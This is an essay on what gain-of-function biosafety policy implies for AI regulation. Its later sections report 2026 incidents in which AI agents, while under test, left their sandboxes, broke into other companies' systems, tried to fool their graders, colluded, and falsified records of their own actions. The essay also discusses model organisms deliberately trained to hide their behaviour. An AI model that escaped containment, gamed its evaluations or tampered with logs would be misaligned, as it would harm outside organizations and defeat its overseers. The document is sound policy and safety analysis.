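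A defender of the footnote could answer that the letter's signers also wanted something narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue. The 2014 pause also did roughly what the signers hoped theirs would do. Some risky work stopped while officials and scientists designed a way to review it, and restarted once they finished. The length of this process should have been less encouraging to the signers, because they had asked for a minimum of six months.

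The precedent does not extend to enforcement. The government could stop 21 projects by withholding their funding, but private companies were paying to train the successors to GPT-4. The government moratorium that the signers wanted as a fallback would have required a power over private research that the government did not use in 2014. The flu researchers' own pause is a better precedent for the signers' first request, a voluntary halt. But those researchers studied a single virus and would not have lost customers by waiting.

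The footnote therefore supports the modest claim that a government can interrupt risky research it funds. A letter written today could cite a stronger precedent. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the new policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research, though the policy's main penalty is still the loss of federal money.

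### A warning about acting too late

Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, treats the same history as a failure to avoid repeating. In a Washington Examiner opinion article, *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), he accuses officials of having funded gain-of-function research without adequate safeguards. He thinks AI developers are now advancing their technology with just as little restraint. He mentions recent cases in which AI models broke into other companies' systems, and a statement by 1,370 employees of AI companies who feared that AI's abilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them.

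Borelli does not want to copy the funding ban, which the article calls an "extreme approach," and proposes milder measures: mandatory reporting of AI incidents, federal cybersecurity rules that also cover models used only inside a company, and eventually "speed limits" and brakes on AI development. Borelli thinks limits would be pointless unless China accepted them too, and wants Trump to raise the subject with Xi Jinping.

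The article's opening treats the pandemic as the result of a scientific disaster, though this remains in dispute. According to The New Atlantis, mainstream scientific opinion still favors a natural origin, while several American agencies, including the CIA, favor a laboratory origin with low or moderate confidence. The warning doesn't depend on that premise, because if experiments could plausibly have started a pandemic, the government had reason to control them whether or not they did.

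A bigger problem is that the government had already adopted a policy on misusable research in 2012, paused funding in 2014, and introduced the review framework in 2017. None of these led officials to give EcoHealth's coronavirus project extra scrutiny, and American safety rules were hard to enforce in laboratories abroad. The history is better evidence that a government can regulate early and still miss the work that people later worry about most.

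Borelli's proposal for compulsory incident reports fits this version of the warning well, because a report can reveal a danger that nobody thought to include in a rule. The "speed limits" fit it badly. The article doesn't explain what the government would measure, or how anyone would know that a company had gone too fast.

### Banning one to practice for the other

*Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, an online forum thread, considers a more indirect use of the precedent, in which people who want a worldwide ban on dangerous AI might first campaign for one on gain-of-function research.

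The thread gives several reasons to try. Campaigners could learn skills that carry over to AI, and even if they failed, they would find out which methods don't work. Mistakes would also do less damage in biology, which the writer thought was much less likely than AI to kill everyone. A clumsy attempt to regulate AI could make the industry hostile. It could also give one political party a reputation for being against AI, which might push the other into opposing any restrictions.

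The writer was also unsure whether a ban was achievable or would teach anything useful, and noted that well-informed people disagreed. Leading biosecurity specialists did not seem focused on a ban, apparently because they saw easier ways to reduce the danger. Participants in the same discussion also cited gain-of-function research as a reason for pessimism, arguing that if governments could not coordinate on a comparatively easy case, they were unlikely to do so on AI.

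The American funding ban is a partial test of whether restricting gain-of-function research is good practice for restricting AI, and the results do not favor the idea. Biology proved a poor place to practice without making political enemies, because opinions about the origin of COVID-19 now follow party lines and the dispute over gain-of-function research became part of the same fight. The ban also came about fifteen years after the first ferret experiments, and campaigners who expect dangerous AI soon would not have that long.

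The people who won restrictions on gain-of-function research have had little practice at the hardest parts of an AI ban, which are controlling private companies and getting other countries to agree. Campaigning for an international treaty, or for a law that covered private laboratories, would give them more relevant experience. Such a campaign would still have to be justified by its benefits to biosafety alone, because nobody knows how much of the experience would transfer to AI.

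### Vague rules and harmless research

Opponents of AI restrictions can point out that the gain-of-function rules covered work that few people feared. Under the 2026 policy, changing which animals a virus can infect is one of seven results that may lead to a ban. Adapting a flu virus to mice for drug tests seems to qualify. The funding decision then depends on whether the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences," which the policy defines as an event with "a substantially negative outcome." Two sensible reviewers who applied that definition and weighed the possible medical benefits, as a footnote directs, could easily disagree about whether to stop the funding.

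Lipsitch, who had liked the 2024 version, thought officials might apply the new policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive," as SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that the policy's broad categories would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

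Restrictions on gain-of-function research have already done some harm. Huxiu's Chinese-language account *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025 and that about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. A treatment-resistant strain of tuberculosis would be dangerous, so a few of the tuberculosis projects may have deserved a closer look, but the suspension of the antibody studies is much harder to explain.

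AI rules could easily have the same fault. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that developers and policymakers still lack clear, consistent boundaries for which abilities are most dangerous, even within biology. During the pandemic, for example, researchers used AI models to predict which changes would help the coronavirus escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. A law against models with "dangerous biological abilities" might forbid a tool that vaccine designers need.

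Lawmakers could choose a more technical trigger, but people may be able to get the same result another way. About 21% of the papers that Schuerger and colleagues studied used serial passage, in which scientists infect one animal or cell culture after another and let the pathogen evolve. This needs only basic equipment, and a rule about gene editing would not cover it.

A rule about how developers first train an AI model would have a similar gap. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues describe how other researchers later trained it on 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

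These are strong arguments against loose wording but weaker ones against restrictions in general, because some definitions have worked better than others. The 2014 pause stopped 21 projects in a field that was producing hundreds of papers a year. Its narrow wording left most harmless research unaffected, but it also failed to cover the EcoHealth project.

### Would the research move elsewhere?

Another objection is that restricting research in one country merely sends it abroad. Schuerger and colleagues found that researchers at American institutions contributed to about 53% of the papers in their study, and those at Chinese institutions to about 21%. Scientists outside the United States clearly could continue if Americans stopped. But the study covered only papers in English, and the shares are not evidence that anyone moved an experiment because of the 2014 pause.

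The EcoHealth grant complicates this objection because it paid for some of the work in Wuhan with American money. American funding rules could have restricted that work if they had covered it. The 2026 policy bars funding for research in "countries of concern" and requires funded laboratories elsewhere to meet American safety standards.

The US government has no such hold over a foreign AI company that pays for its own research. The objection is therefore stronger for AI, and Borelli largely accepts it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. If foreign developers were well behind, a restriction would still gain some time, which governments could use to negotiate. The objection is a good reason to seek an international agreement, and a reason to be cautious about strict national rules until there is one.

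### Why the gap in private funding favors a statute

Like most American biosafety rules, the gain-of-function rules have applied to federally funded research. In 2014 the government could only encourage privately funded scientists to join the pause. A critic could reasonably complain that such rules burden publicly funded scientists but leave companies unrestricted.

The 2026 policy extends the conditions attached to federal funding. A university that accepts federal money for life sciences must check all its research in the field and report potentially dangerous projects funded by others. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar controls, and warned that refusing may hurt its chances of federal funding later. The government admits in the policy's first footnote that it needs "additional statutory action" to stop all such research in the United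 States. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that a working group will consider how to deal with private funding.

Private investors pay for nearly all frontier AI development, so a rule attached to research grants would miss almost all of it. That is a decisive objection to copying the grant conditions, but not to regulating AI by statute, which can bind people who take no public money. The select-agent program already does this, and Schuerger and colleagues mention that Florida has banned gain-of-function research under state law. If the federal rules failed because they missed private laboratories, that is a reason to regulate AI by statute.

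Statutes have disadvantages too. The government rewrote its gain-of-function rules in 2017, 2024 and 2026, and if Congress had enacted the 2014 definition, the law might still restrict work on only three kinds of virus. Congress could avoid this by putting the basic duties in the statute and letting an agency update the list of restricted activities. A scientist who misunderstands a grant condition may lose funding, but someone who misunderstands a law could face fines or prosecution, so an AI statute would need a clearer definition than the one in the 2026 policy.

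### Defining the activity first

The best-supported lesson for AI is that a government should decide exactly what it is restricting before restricting it. A narrow definition let the EcoHealth project through in 2014, and a broad one stopped antibody studies in 2025. The case for a statute is almost as well supported, although it rests more on how companies pay for AI than on events in biology. The footnote's claim about society and the idea of a rehearsal are much weaker.

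People who oppose any restriction could use "define it first" as an excuse for permanent delay, since fifteen years of argument have not produced an agreed definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. But officials did not wait for a definition before the 2014 pause. They chose three kinds of virus that could plausibly cause a pandemic, let funding agencies rule on doubtful experiments case by case, and worked on a broader policy during the pause. An AI regulator could likewise start with a few clearly dangerous activities and add others later.

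A similar disagreement followed a 2025 statement, also from the Future of Life Institute, that called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that Dean Ball and other critics objected to the lack of detail about how a moratorium would work. Scott Alexander and others replied that a shared statement can motivate people to work out the details. That is a fair defense of an open letter, but it would not justify a law that left companies unsure what was forbidden.

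Gain-of-function policy also offers a practical method for writing a better definition. *Case Studies to Inform Discussions about Defining and Evaluating GoF Studies* (Meyer, Ritterson and colleagues, 2016) presents invented research projects so that officials could discuss which ones a proposed definition should cover. People drafting an AI rule could do the same with a vaccine-design tool, a general chatbot, and a small model retrained on dangerous data. If the drafters couldn't agree on which of these the rule covered, companies wouldn't be able to either.

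The 2026 policy is vague, but it includes a sensible procedure for unexpected results. A scientist who finds that an experiment may meet the definition of dangerous research must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, so a duty to stop and report would be more useful than a rule that relied on their predictions. The policy also lets researchers first decide for themselves whether a project meets the definition, but the new review body can audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year.

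The 2026 policy exempts purely computational research, even if somebody uses a model to design a new pathogen, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. It applies once a research proposal includes plans to make the pathogen. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that a White House group will monitor AI's use in biology instead. The exemption leaves a possible danger uncontrolled, but plans to make a pathogen are relatively easy to define, so researchers can tell whether the policy applies to their work.

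Nextgov also reports that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman signed a letter in June 2026 asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. A seller knows when it has received an order, so lawmakers would not have to define a dangerous AI model to regulate that step. The rule would address only one way AI might cause a catastrophe.

For the other dangers, lawmakers would need to restrict the models themselves. Training a frontier model is fairly easy to recognize, because it is expensive and few companies can do it, but defining which models are too dangerous to build is harder. A law that simply prohibited giving a model dangerous abilities might also prohibit some of the experiments developers run to find out whether it could acquire them. Critics have compared these experiments to gain-of-function research.

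## Is testing AI for dangerous abilities a form of gain-of-function research?

Safety researchers sometimes train an AI model to deceive people, or to get better at something dangerous, in order to study the result. Virologists give a similar justification for gain-of-function experiments, which they say help predict outbreaks and prepare vaccines. If the two kinds of work are alike, AI safety research might need similar restrictions. But people apply the label "gain-of-function" to at least four activities, which differ in how much danger they add.

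| Activity | What is new afterwards | Rough biological counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring an ability that a model already has | Knowledge about the model | Testing whether a patient's virus resists a drug |
| Drawing out a hidden ability by further training | A version of the model that is easier to use for harm | Adapting a virus to a new host |
| Training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it | Worse behavior, with roughly the same abilities | Giving a laboratory mouse a disease |
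| Training a more capable model | New abilities, some of which nobody predicted | Making a new organism without knowing all it can do |

### Which activities add a danger

Measuring a model's abilities adds the least to them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of three Anthropic models, one of them not yet released. Each model played a research assistant at an AI company, a job that would give it chances to sabotage future systems. The tests gave the models no new abilities. Anthropic describes the results of its own simulated tests as early warning signs, not real-world incidents. A test can still cause harm if the model gets out of the test environment, as happened at OpenAI in 2026, but the remedy is to make that environment more secure.

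Drawing out a hidden ability is closer to enhancing a virus. Testers retrain a model because a thief or a customer might do the same, and a test without retraining could miss what the model can do. If they succeed, they have deliberately made a more dangerous version. How much danger this adds depends on who else could have done it. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, as researchers did when they trained Evo 2 on human viruses. If only the developer has the weights, retraining adds the risk that someone will steal the more dangerous version.

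Training a more capable model, which is not a safety test, can add the most danger. Borelli's Washington Examiner article applied the gain-of-function comparison to AI development in general. The comparison fits that better than it fits most safety research.

### What counts as a dangerous function?

In *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, the writer tries to separate ordinary AI progress from the dangerous kind. The writer defines a capability as something people want a system to do, such as cure cancer, and a gain of function as something "no sane person" would want it to do, such as know whether it has been deployed in the real world. That knowledge could let a system behave well only during tests. The writer is unsure of the distinction and calls it a spectrum.

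The definition fails for abilities with both good and bad uses. A company might want a model to find security flaws in its software so that it can fix them, while a criminal would want the same model to find them first.

One commenter suggested looking at particular functions instead. The commenter argued that in biology the term covers changes in how a pathogen causes disease, how it spreads and which hosts it can infect, but not altering a bacterium to produce insulin. AI researchers would likewise have to decide which functions are dangerous to develop. For example, the commenter said, Google DeepMind probably shouldn't train Gato, its general-purpose system, to find previously unknown security flaws. Another reader objected that "all technological development is gain-of-function research on matter," so only the danger of the new function matters.

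Both replies imply that, in practice, nobody can tell whether an AI experiment counts as gain-of-function research until someone has listed the dangerous functions.

### Mice or viruses

AI safety researchers call models that they train to misbehave "model organisms," after the mice and other species that biologists study to learn about human disease. In the 2023 essay *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, researchers at Anthropic proposed building such models to find out what causes misalignment and which methods detect or remove it. A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Hubinger explained in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that these models could also be used to test the arguments that companies make about a system's safety.

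The danger from a misbehaving model depends on what it can do and what it can reach. It may resemble a mouse with cancer, which endangers nobody outside the laboratory, or an enhanced virus, which could endanger people elsewhere. The Anthropic researchers acknowledged that they would be "actively building models that are more dangerous than what would otherwise exist." They considered the risk small because the best models of 2023 still failed tests of whether they could copy themselves and operate on their own. They also planned to retrain existing models instead of building new ones, and assumed that nobody would release the results publicly. Starting early, with the smallest models that could show a problem, would keep the risk as low as possible.

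Using small models therefore limits the danger as using weakened *E. coli* did after Asilomar, because a model that can do very little is safer to study even if it escapes. But the argument becomes less convincing as models improve. By September 2026 Anthropic had reported that one of its models could meaningfully help someone make a known biological weapon. A deceptive version of that model would need a new safety argument, and the 2023 essay recommended reassessing the risks after some progress.

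*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should change a model's behavior while preserving its general abilities. The reason is scientific, since researchers can learn little about capable models from a damaged one. Checking that those abilities were preserved would also show whether the training had made the model more powerful. Three of the earlier projects in the paper's comparison reported how often their models misbehaved, but little or nothing about the models' general abilities.

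Realism can also conflict with safety. *AuditBench* (2026) provides a set of models with hidden behaviors for comparing the tools that auditors use to find those behaviors. A model that reveals its hidden behavior when asked is too easy to catch, so the researchers trained the models, to varying degrees, not to reveal it. In an earlier exercise, three out of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, but people can't repeat such a test once they know the answer. The new models make repeated comparisons possible, but building them meant creating systems that conceal what they do.

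### A model that became hostile unexpectedly

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, retrained several models to write computer code with security flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba that anyone can download. The researchers expected the models to learn only this task, but some also gave violent advice in answer to harmless questions, or asserted that AI should enslave humans. Like the Australian scientists who accidentally made mousepox more lethal, the team got an unplanned result. It then produced the effect deliberately to study it.

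The retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. In the published *Peer Review File*, a *Nature* referee commenting on an earlier draft noted that every model except GPT-4o had a rate of about 3% or less on a separate set of questions. The training mainly affected what the models tended to do, and there is little reason to think it gave them powerful new abilities.

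The experiments showed that a narrow change can damage a model's behavior in unrelated areas. This did not happen when the training examples included a request for flawed code, for instance for teaching, so the apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter. It did happen in a version of Qwen that had not been trained to act as an assistant, so that training is not a necessary cause. Other researchers got similar results with bad medical and financial advice, and with models that had learned to cheat on their tasks. Any company that retrains models can use these findings, though one referee thought earlier findings could readily explain the effect.

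A stolen copy of the retrained Qwen would be a somewhat nastier version of a model that is already public. The retraining method matters more, and the team published its training data and instructions for repeating the experiments. A referee praised this as a valuable resource. The bird flu papers, by contrast, caused a dispute over whether to publish their methods.

The behavior can also spread through data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, describes an experiment that used Betley and colleagues' flawed code to make a misaligned model. The researchers had this model generate lists of numbers, removed any with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model still became misaligned. The researchers did this on purpose, but someone who reused such data by mistake might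 not notice anything wrong with it.

That result weakens an argument in *Is there a case for AI gain-of-function research?*, a tentative post arguing that accidental leaks are less of a worry for AI than for biology. Its hypothetical example is a harmful component that someone would have to install deliberately. The post's greater worry is that a malicious person could use such a component after researchers released it, and that risk still applies to any published method.

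Biosafety committees have no authority over experiments on software. The journal's referees reviewed the work only after the team had finished it and posted a version online in February 2025. In two rounds of reports, the referees argued about its novelty, its methods and the name "emergent misalignment." One asked the team to test defenses against the effect, but none asked how the team had contained the models.

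On the four-question test, this study gives weak support for the argument that AI researchers need outside approval because virologists do. The argument depends on the experiment being a possible danger to outsiders and on reviewers being able to recognize that danger beforehand. Much federally funded biological research meets both conditions, though the mousepox result surprised everyone. The Qwen experiment barely met either. A committee would probably have approved a plan to train a small model on bad code. A duty to stop and report unexpected results, like the one in the 2026 federal policy on pathogens, would have suited this case better. Whether an AI rule reproduced the useful parts of biosafety would depend on which experiments it covered and what the reviewers could do.

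### Should outsiders have to approve the tests?

*Analogous Risks and Lessons for AI Model Red Teaming*, a 2024 project by Roberts for a course on AI governance, compared virology with red teaming, the practice of attacking an AI model to find its weaknesses and unknown abilities. Roberts, who had a background in bioethics and health policy, saw deep similarities between the two, but wrote that gain-of-function research was controversial and "highly regulated," while red teaming had received "nothing but positive regard and encouragement."

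Some of that difference is justified, because red teamers who only probe a model are measuring what it can already do. The difference is harder to justify when they retrain a powerful model to be more dangerous. The contrast also makes virology sound more tightly controlled than it was, since the federal review framework covered only federally funded work and reviewers apparently rejected nothing outright.

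The review article *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) warns that self-regulation creates conflicts of interest and suggests that an international body could require prior approval for high-risk AI research, much as institutional review boards do in medicine. Those boards mainly protect study participants. An institutional biosafety committee is a better precedent because it also considers people outside the laboratory who never agreed to the risk.

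There are good reasons to want such a committee. The researchers who volunteer to build dangerous models may well be the ones who worry least about them, and people tend to overlook the risks of their own projects, as biologists did in the 1970s.

The opposing argument is that review would suppress evidence that regulators need. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide for policymakers from a Washington think tank, explains that the most concerning behaviors appear only in tests designed to elicit them. If a review committee blocked those tests, officials might conclude that the models were safe. The Anthropic researchers thought that companies and governments would need strong evidence before accepting costly measures such as a pause. They hoped for a scientific consensus like the one behind the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Delay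 could also make the research riskier, because it would then be done on later, more capable models. AI companies that controlled the committee might also refuse experiments whose results could embarrass them.

Defenders of the research can add that a new strain of bird flu might never exist unless a scientist makes it, whereas companies are already building more capable AI, which could become misaligned by itself. Models can become broadly misaligned after learning to cheat, which is some evidence for this. But if misalignment turned out to be rare in ordinary training, researchers who created it in a powerful model would be adding an avoidable danger.

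Ordinary biosafety practice is more useful here than the history of funding bans because it treats experiments differently depending on their risk. NIH's 2026 draft, for example, would give some low-risk work a lighter review. An AI rule could similarly exempt measurement and most research on small models, but require independent approval before anyone retrained a frontier model to be better at a listed dangerous ability or to hide its behavior.

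Reviewers could borrow some questions from biologists too, such as whether an experiment on a weaker model would show the same thing, who could copy the retrained model, and when the team would delete it. They could also ask whether a harmless behavior could stand in for a harmful one. For example, to test whether a monitor catches sabotage, researchers could train a model to plant a bug that deletes one worthless file. If the committee ruled only on precautions and had a deadline, it would have less opportunity to suppress unwelcome results.

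Deciding how capable a model must be before these precautions are needed requires evidence about AI, which the biological comparison can't provide. The comparison does give a reason not to regulate only the tests. Under such a rule, a company could build a model without permission, but its safety team would need permission to retrain it.

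## Laboratory-leak comparisons after AI systems escaped test environments in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that in 2026, during tests of dangerous abilities, AI agents (models that work through long tasks with little supervision) had left their test environments and broken into other organizations' computers. The virologist Angela Rasmussen retold the events as a series of virus leaks and asked why no outsider had stepped in. A month earlier, she and other biologists had criticized Anthropic for how it judged virus research.

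### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

The first public account came from a victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had found an intruder in part of its live systems. Within a week, OpenAI said that the attackers were its own models, which had left their test environment to cheat on an internal test of their hacking ability.

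METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some had received unintentionally impossible tasks and looked for ways to fool the program that graded their work. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how that program worked, and less to steal the answers. The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

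Other incidents followed. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had breached a second company, that Anthropic's Claude models had hacked three companies during testing, and that in September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) adds attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States, and cites a report that the companies were looking into tens of thousands of experiments that had gone wrong, many of them probably in trivial ways.

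OpenAI and Anthropic had both turned off some of their usual safeguards. OpenAI said it had done so intentionally for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions. Testers can have a good reason to remove filters, because otherwise they may measure the filters instead of the model. Similarly, a biologist may need the full-strength virus rather than a weakened strain, but must then work at a higher containment level. The two companies removed one barrier without making the others strong enough.

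### The escapes retold as virus leaks

*Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) is a satire presented as a thought experiment. A new virus leaks from Lab 1 and infects a competing laboratory, and another virus reaches Europe. Lab 2 also has leaks, and boasts that it has engineered a virus so dangerous that only a few powerful laboratories may know about it. Lab 1's viruses later infect the government of Australia. Labs 3 and 4 eagerly announce their own leaks, and Labs 1 and 2 then admit to thousands. Between episodes, an imagined member of the public asks for an investigation, then for stricter regulation and outside oversight, and finally concludes that these people should not be regulating themselves.

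Without the jokes, the argument runs:

1. Comparable losses of containment should meet with comparable oversight.
2. A virus laboratory that lost containment like this would face outside oversight.
3. AI developers do not.
4. Therefore, AI developers should face outside oversight too.

**Premise 1** is sound if the oversight consists of notification and investigation. The companies were responsible for containing something dangerous, and it reached people who had never agreed to the risk. The fact that nobody was hurt is a weak defense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) grants that the Hugging Face attack did little economic damage but fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet. Biosafety rules also require laboratories to report exposures that make nobody ill.

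The word "infected" exaggerates what happened. Someone who catches a virus can pass it on after the laboratory has closed, whereas the attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12. If agents copied themselves onto computers their developer did not control, quarantine would be a better model for the response than it was in July. The escapes were worse than a leak in another respect, because the agents worked hard to tamper with records, which microbes don't do. That is a reason to have somebody independent establish what the agents did.

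A different analogy could suggest a different remedy. If a security firm hired hundreds of people to practice breaking into a dummy building and they broke into the one next door, most listeners would think of the police and a claim for damages before they thought of inspectors. Rasmussen's analogy has the advantage of drawing attention to the research, which the company could otherwise soon repeat.

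Premise 2 overstates how well biology is regulated. Rasmussen writes that virology "is actually regulated at the institutional, local, federal, and sometimes international level," and that virologists are not allowed to take catastrophic risks. The first claim fairly describes an American university that studies Ebola virus, but not a company that pays for its own research on an unlisted virus. Frontier developers are more like the company.

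The second claim is harder to defend. NIH supported the experiments that made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and many scientists thought this work could have started a pandemic. The textbook chapter *Biosafety and Biosecurity* lists a laboratory accident and an escape from a vaccine trial as the leading explanations of the 1977 influenza pandemic. Alison Young, a journalist interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, has spent more than 15 years uncovering accidents at prestigious American laboratories.

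The American Society for Microbiology's *Nearer the Bench Than the Beltway* describes a commentary by Dave Franz and James Le Duc, who had each run a major American laboratory for dangerous pathogens. They wanted to entrust safety to the leaders of research organizations rather than to government agents. Their argument resembles the case for letting AI companies police themselves, but it relied on those leaders' long experience in managing dangerous work safely. AI developers have had little time to build such a record with autonomous agents.

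Premise 3 was too simple by October 2026, because AI developers had acquired some duties to report. California's SB 53 requires large developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, but loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Agents that learn to falsify their records might qualify, but a company would have many grounds to dispute this. A break-in at another company that injures nobody, which is what Rasmussen was satirizing, may therefore not be reportable.

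Even a clear duty to report would not meet most of the demands of Rasmussen's imagined public. No American agency had clear authority to enter OpenAI after the attack, examine its tests and decide whether they could continue. Premise 3 is therefore true of inspection and suspension but only partly true of reporting.

Her argument holds if it is narrowed to say that AI developers whose agents reach outside systems should face the same oversight as select-agent laboratories, which is stricter than the oversight of biology in general. Parity with biology might bring only the rules for a private laboratory, which would leave the companies regulated about as they were before.

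### Does European law cover tests?

The European Union had more power to intervene. By mid-October the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's account of a Euronews report. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The Next Web also reported that some lawyers argue the EU's AI Act does not cover such tests. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. On this reading, a developer has no obligations to the Commission under the Act if an unreleased model escapes from a test, however serious the results.

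The Commission could reply in at least two ways. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real companies. A defender of the developers could answer that this phrase refers to planned trials in the outside world, and nobody had planned one here. The second reply depends on which models took part. METR lists GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI used only internally. If OpenAI was already selling one of the models in Europe, it would be harder to argue that the test came before the model reached the market.

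Whatever lawyers decide, biosafety is a good reason to narrow the exemption for AI research. Biosafety rules apply mainly to research because a pathogen is dangerous as soon as a laboratory has it. Exempting AI research made sense while legislators expected harm to begin once customers had the models. MacCarthy and Beier point out that the 2026 incidents happened during development and testing, before any outsider had access to the models. They want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research. A narrower exemption could still cover a university that trains a small model on an isolated computer, but it would exclude tests in which capable agents could reach other people's systems if the barriers failed.

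### What a biosafety-style response would require

A rule modelled on the select-agent program would first require the developer to promptly notify a public agency and every organization whose systems its agents had entered. Hugging Face had to detect the intrusion itself. An organization with weaker defenses might never find out. Rasmussen's satire similarly includes leaks that nobody noticed because the hosts did not become very sick.

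If developers have tens of thousands of incidents to investigate, an agency that received an urgent report of each would soon stop reading them. NIH's 2026 proposal separates near misses from real accidents, and AI rules could do the same. Developers would report an agent's failed attempts at forbidden actions to a confidential database, but would have to give notice within a day or so if an agent reached an outside system.

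Outside investigation is harder to arrange, but METR's work shows that it is possible. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six, over three visits. OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, and it gave them more than a thousand complete records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR praised the company's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

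OpenAI chose the period the investigation would cover. Earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans for fixing the problem were out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the arrangement. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted in the text.

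METR also admitted that its staff knew a harsh account might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stood by their conclusions. But federal laboratory inspectors don't need to be invited back, so they have less reason to be tactful.

METR has since called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave as well as what they did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to search the training data for similar incidents, and ideally remove parts of the data to see whether the behavior changed. This would require far more access than visiting investigators normally get. It would also require expert staff, because legal power alone would not have been enough to make sense of the records. The METR team had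 so many records to read that it had to delegate much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The last element is suspension. OpenAI paused training on its own authority, while a laboratory that the select-agent program has suspended cannot decide for itself when to reopen. An AI regulator with the power to suspend work should use it narrowly. It could stop a particular kind of test until the company had fixed its containment, and let unrelated work continue. Halting all of a company's safety tests while training went on would be a mistake, because the company would build more capable models while learning less about them.

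Amodei proposed part of this in September 2026. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, check whether each developer kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. His precedent was banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to the arrangement immediately and wanted governments to impose it on its competitors. These evaluators would learn of an escape much sooner than METR did, but the proposal doesn't give them the power to stop the work.

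Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but asked whether the industry should be permitted to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei would answer that the plan needs governments as well as companies. In its second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, partly with government support. The third step is an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Karpf's question applies most strongly to the first step, as long as companies adopt it voluntarily.

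### Anthropic's five biological cases

The other dispute of September 2026 concerned literal biological risk, in which AI might help someone make a pathogen or toxin. On September 10 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which includes five cases of scientists using Claude for work that could support a biological weapons program:

- A group sought help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes carry. They planned to do the work at a military research institute.
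- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals.
- An applicant used Claude to write a complete grant proposal about how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system.
- A researcher built a collection of venom molecules, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines.
- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national program and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports.

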